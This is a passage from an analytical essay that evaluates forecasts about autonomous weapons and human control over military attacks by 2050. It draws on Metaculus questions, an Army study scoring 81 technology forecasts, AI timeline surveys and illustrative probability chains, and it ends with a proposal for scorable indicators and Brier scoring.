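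The participants' forecast about communications was more accurate. They expected attacks on networks to be a critical weakness for robots, and in Ukraine jamming often determines whether a pilot can steer a drone. But the article gives no probabilities. The thirty participants also discussed the question together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among thirty people who answered separately.

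### A question with a closing date

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probability estimates for questions with fixed closing dates. One question was whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025. It resolved "no" in January 2025, according to *What happens when war gets automated?* by Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that had cited the forecast in its report on autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge calls the outcome close, pointing to the drones in Ukraine.

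None of the other methods has produced a result as clear as this "no", but one answer is weak evidence of how good the forecasters are. Suppose one person had given "yes" a 10 percent chance and another had given it 40 percent. They would have given "no" 90 and 60 percent, so the outcome would favour the first forecaster by only 1.5 to 1. If ten unrelated questions with the same two forecasts all resolved "no", they would favour the first by about 58 to 1.

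The question was also narrow because it covered only assassination. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 did not assassinate anyone, even if it chose its own target. Machines could take over many decisions about force while every question about assassination resolved "no". A newer Metaculus forecast, which Founders Pledge also cites, gives a 75 percent chance that small autonomous killer drones will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That question also leaves out the use of such weapons by armies in war.

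### How 81 forecasts for 2020 turned out

The best test of long-range military forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It covers 81 forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020, taken from five sets of writings: a magazine article, a think-tank report, papers from an army study, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by Ralph Peters, then an army intelligence officer. A typical forecast was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

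Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the army, then judged whether the technology existed. At least four of them assessed each statement. A statement counted as true if somebody in any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered the system for sale or used it even experimentally. The assessors could give partial credit between 0 and 1. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable assessors and to clear published evidence.

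The average score was 0.76, but it varied greatly with the kind of technology:

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The first three categories averaged 0.87 and the other four 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of the rest. This is encouraging for the technical part of the 2021 forecast, which is mostly about sensing and processing information.

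A score of 0.76 may be less impressive than it sounds, because Kott and Perconti don't compare it with what an unskilled forecaster would have scored. Some of the statements were safe, such as the one that armies would make wide use of computers on the battlefield. Another safe one, from Peters's novel, was that a gun would find a target and fire automatically, which Phalanx had been able to do at sea since 1980. Other statements nearly contradict each other. O'Hanlon predicted no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while Peters and the magazine article predicted an aircraft with a laser that could destroy another aircraft. O'Hanlon and Peters also disagreed about electromagnetic guns. One statement in each pair was likely to score well whatever happened, and these four make up nearly half of the nine statements about weapons against visible targets.

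The measured accuracy of forecasts also depends on what counts as success. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 percent of technology forecasts with horizons of 11 years or more succeeded. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. If someone predicted a technology for 25 years ahead and it arrived after 10, the forecast would fail Fye's test and pass Kott and Perconti's. Their rule is more suitable for judging whether a weapon will exist by 2050, but a 15-year error would matter a lot to an army deciding when to buy one.

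Kott and Perconti acknowledge a larger gap in their test, which did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicts five inventions gets a perfect score even after missing ten others. Kott and Perconti also removed the original authors' caveats. If an author wrote that a system was possible given enough progress, they tested the statement that it would be available. Both men held senior posts at the laboratory, Perconti as its director, and an army laboratory has an interest in showing that long-range research planning works.

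Kott and Perconti's choice of what to measure is the main limit on using their work to forecast human control. They left out how widely armies had adopted each technology because, they argue, armies often wait for a military need before fielding it. They think technical progress should be forecast separately from political or military developments. None of the 81 statements is about how much control people will keep. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to assess, such as one about the "growing role of information", and they might have dropped Watts and Bode's central claim for the same reason.

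### Whether military AI will stay narrow

In 2021, Watts and Bode did not mention language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write about, summarise or answer questions on almost any subject. Wood and colleagues report that companies advertise them to armed forces for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining a changing situation. By 2026, according to the anonymous source mentioned earlier, a language model was helping American planners in the war against Iran.

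Such a model doesn't fit the definition of narrow AI, because nobody built it for one specific task, but it isn't general AI either. It can summarise an intercepted conversation, compare two plans of attack and write software. Wood and colleagues quote Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it has so many uses. The premise that only narrow AI will matter before 2050 is already out of date for software that advises, though less so for the small programs that recognise vehicles from a drone.

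General-purpose models are also improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

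These tasks are mainly software work, done without smoke, jamming or an enemy, and a system that succeeds half the time would be unfit to choose targets. So the figures don't show that general AI is close or that armies could trust such a model with a weapon. But they make it risky to assume that AI will advance only in the narrow tasks of 2021.

Forecasts of general AI differ by almost two decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events. On Metaculus in July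 2026, the median date was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one, which is easier to achieve.

This gap comes partly from the different definitions and partly from who answers, since anyone can join Metaculus. The institute's panel gave general AI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, though the panel's median answers to two questions need not multiply exactly. The more cautious forecast therefore leaves about a 60 percent chance that general AI will not exist by 2050, which is too low to justify leaving it out of the analysis.

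The staff who analyse images and approve targets work at desks, so an AI that met the institute's definition could do their work without a body. Human-like robots may well be as unlikely as Watts and Bode think, but this work does not require them.

### What general AI would do to the three pressures

General AI would make little difference to the crew of the ship in the missile example, who would gain only a few seconds from faster processing. It would matter more where an armed force sets its own pace. People still weigh the aims of an operation, the law and the likely consequences at human speed. If a machine could do this as well, human reflection would be the slowest step left and the easiest for commanders in a hurry to cut.

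A general system would be more complex than a narrow one. Testers know roughly what to try on a program that recognises vehicles, but nobody could list beforehand everything a general system might do if it were ordered to stop supplies from reaching a town and could choose its own means. However, it might be better than a classifier at noticing that a scene is unusual and asking for help. Its explanations would be fluent, but the operator would still have to work out whether they were true.

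The third pressure might ease if a general AI system supervised a hundred drones by itself and reported to a person twice a day. That person would be under no strain and would know almost nothing about any particular attack. Operators would then lose control, as forecast, without carrying the heavier burdens that were also forecast.

An armed force could also use general AI to check other software. Suppose a targeting program makes 100 errors and a human reviewer catches 10. If a general system then catches 80 percent of the remaining 90, 18 wrong targets get through. People near the targets would be much safer, provided the general system did not make the same mistakes as the targeting program. But humans would still do only a small part of the checking.

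*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that people remained the only decision makers in war through the introduction of the stirrup, firearms and the atomic bomb, and that general AI may break with this history by pushing them aside. The break is less clean than the article suggests, because landmines and automatic guns already took some decisions away from people, though these weapons do not plan campaigns.

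### Three probabilities

The Air Force planners of 2009 and Kott and Perconti separated what technology can do from what armies do with it. The same can help with the 2021 forecast, whose chain of steps reduces to three things that must happen by 2050:

1. Engineers can build faster weapons that perform more complex tasks (capability).
2. Armed forces adopt them and use them in attacks (adoption).
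3. People have less control over individual attacks as a result (loss of control).

Suppose the first has a probability of 0.95. If it happens, the second has a probability of 0.8, and if both happen, the third has a probability of 0.7. The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.53. These numbers are illustrative, and the next table shows the effect of changing one of them.

| Case | Capability | Adoption | Loss of control | All three |
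|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| The technology is certain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Rules or failures in combat halve adoption | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Training and staffing protect control | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Nothing protects control | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

With the starting values, the chance that the forecast fails is about 47 percent. Technology accounts for 5 of those percentage points, adoption for 19 and the last step for 23. Complete certainty about technical progress would raise the chance that the forecast comes true by only 3 points. Replacing the 0.95 for technology with 0.87, Kott and Perconti's average score for information technologies, would still leave that chance at 49 percent, although the score is not strictly a probability. Most public argument about autonomous weapons in 2050 is about what machines will be able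 to do, which on these numbers is the least likely reason for the forecast to fail.

People could reach very different totals if they disagree about how strongly jamming and rivalry will drive adoption, or about how commanders will use the time software saves.

The product of the three steps' probabilities, 0.53, covers only one way of losing control. A commander might loosen the rules of engagement without buying any new software, or general AI might arrive first. If such other causes have a 30 percent chance of reducing control when the three-step route fails, the total rises to about 0.67. Either figure fits the statement by Watts and Bode that the developments "will likely" reduce control. Their unqualified "will" would require a much higher probability. For the three steps together to reach 95 percent, each would need a probability of about 0.98.

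### A version that someone could score

To test the forecast, researchers would have to say whose control they mean. If a loss of control in any one military counts, the forecast is almost certain to come true. If ten militaries each had an independent 53 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose it would be above 99.9 percent. Militaries copy one another, so the real figure would be lower, but still high enough to make the forecast uninteresting.

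A better version would be that by the end of 2050, at least five of the ten countries with the largest military budgets in 2027 will have used weapons that choose their own ground targets, and in most of those that have, people will have less control over individual attacks than in 2027. The next table gives indicators for each part. The thresholds are illustrative, and other researchers might prefer stricter ones.

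| Part | Indicator | Threshold | Dates to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Weapons on sale that choose ground targets without a radio link and pass an independent test with decoys and civilian vehicles | At least three types | 2030, 2035 |
| Adoption | Countries among the ten that have used such a weapon in combat | At least five | 2035, 2040, 2050 |
| Loss of control | Median time a person spends judging one proposed target | Half the 2027 figure or less | 2030, 2040, 2050 |
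| Loss of control | Share of deliberately planted wrong targets that reviewers reject | At least 10 percentage points lower than in 2027 | 2030, 2040, 2050 |
| Loss of control | Share of attacks in which a person chose or approved the particular target | At least 10 percentage points lower than in 2027 | 2030, 2040, 2050 |

A country would count as having lost control if at least two of the last three indicators passed their thresholds. One is not enough, because review times might fall when staff have better pictures, and a person might approve every target and miss every planted error. Requiring two also sets in advance how to judge a country when the indicators disagree. Otherwise, each side could choose the indicator that supported its view in 2050.

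The main obstacle is secrecy, since armed forces are unlikely to publish how many seconds their officers spend reviewing each target. They might allow an auditor to report only the change since 2027. A rival would then learn, for example, that review times had fallen by 40 percent, but not how long they were. If a government refused even that, it would be fairest to record the country's result as "unknown", because a refusal is not proof that control was lost, and recording it as no change would encourage governments to hide their data.

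Researchers could do some of the work without secret data by repeating the Watts and Bode catalogues every five years, choosing the systems by a fixed rule instead of picking them deliberately, and recording how many can attack without approval. That would measure capability and, to a small extent, adoption. The control indicators need a baseline, which somebody has to collect around 2027. It is probably too late to get one for 2021, unless armed forces kept detailed records of how their operators worked.

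Forecasters would then attach a probability, and a standard way to grade it is the Brier score:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 0.53 would score 0.22 if the event happened and 0.28 if it did not, and so would learn little either way. Someone who said 0.95 would score 0.0025 if it happened and 0.90 if it did not. Confident forecasts therefore get much worse scores when they are wrong, while a forecast with no probability can't be scored this way at all.

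Grading the forecast only in 2050 would be too late to be of much use, so the table includes earlier dates. Suppose that by 2035 five of the ten countries have used such weapons in combat. The first two steps would then have happened, and without other evidence, the chance of the whole forecast coming true by this route would rise from 0.53 to 0.7. But if auditors also found that officers still spent as long on each target as in 2027 and still caught as many planted errors, a forecaster would have good reason to go below 0.7, and perhaps below 0.53.
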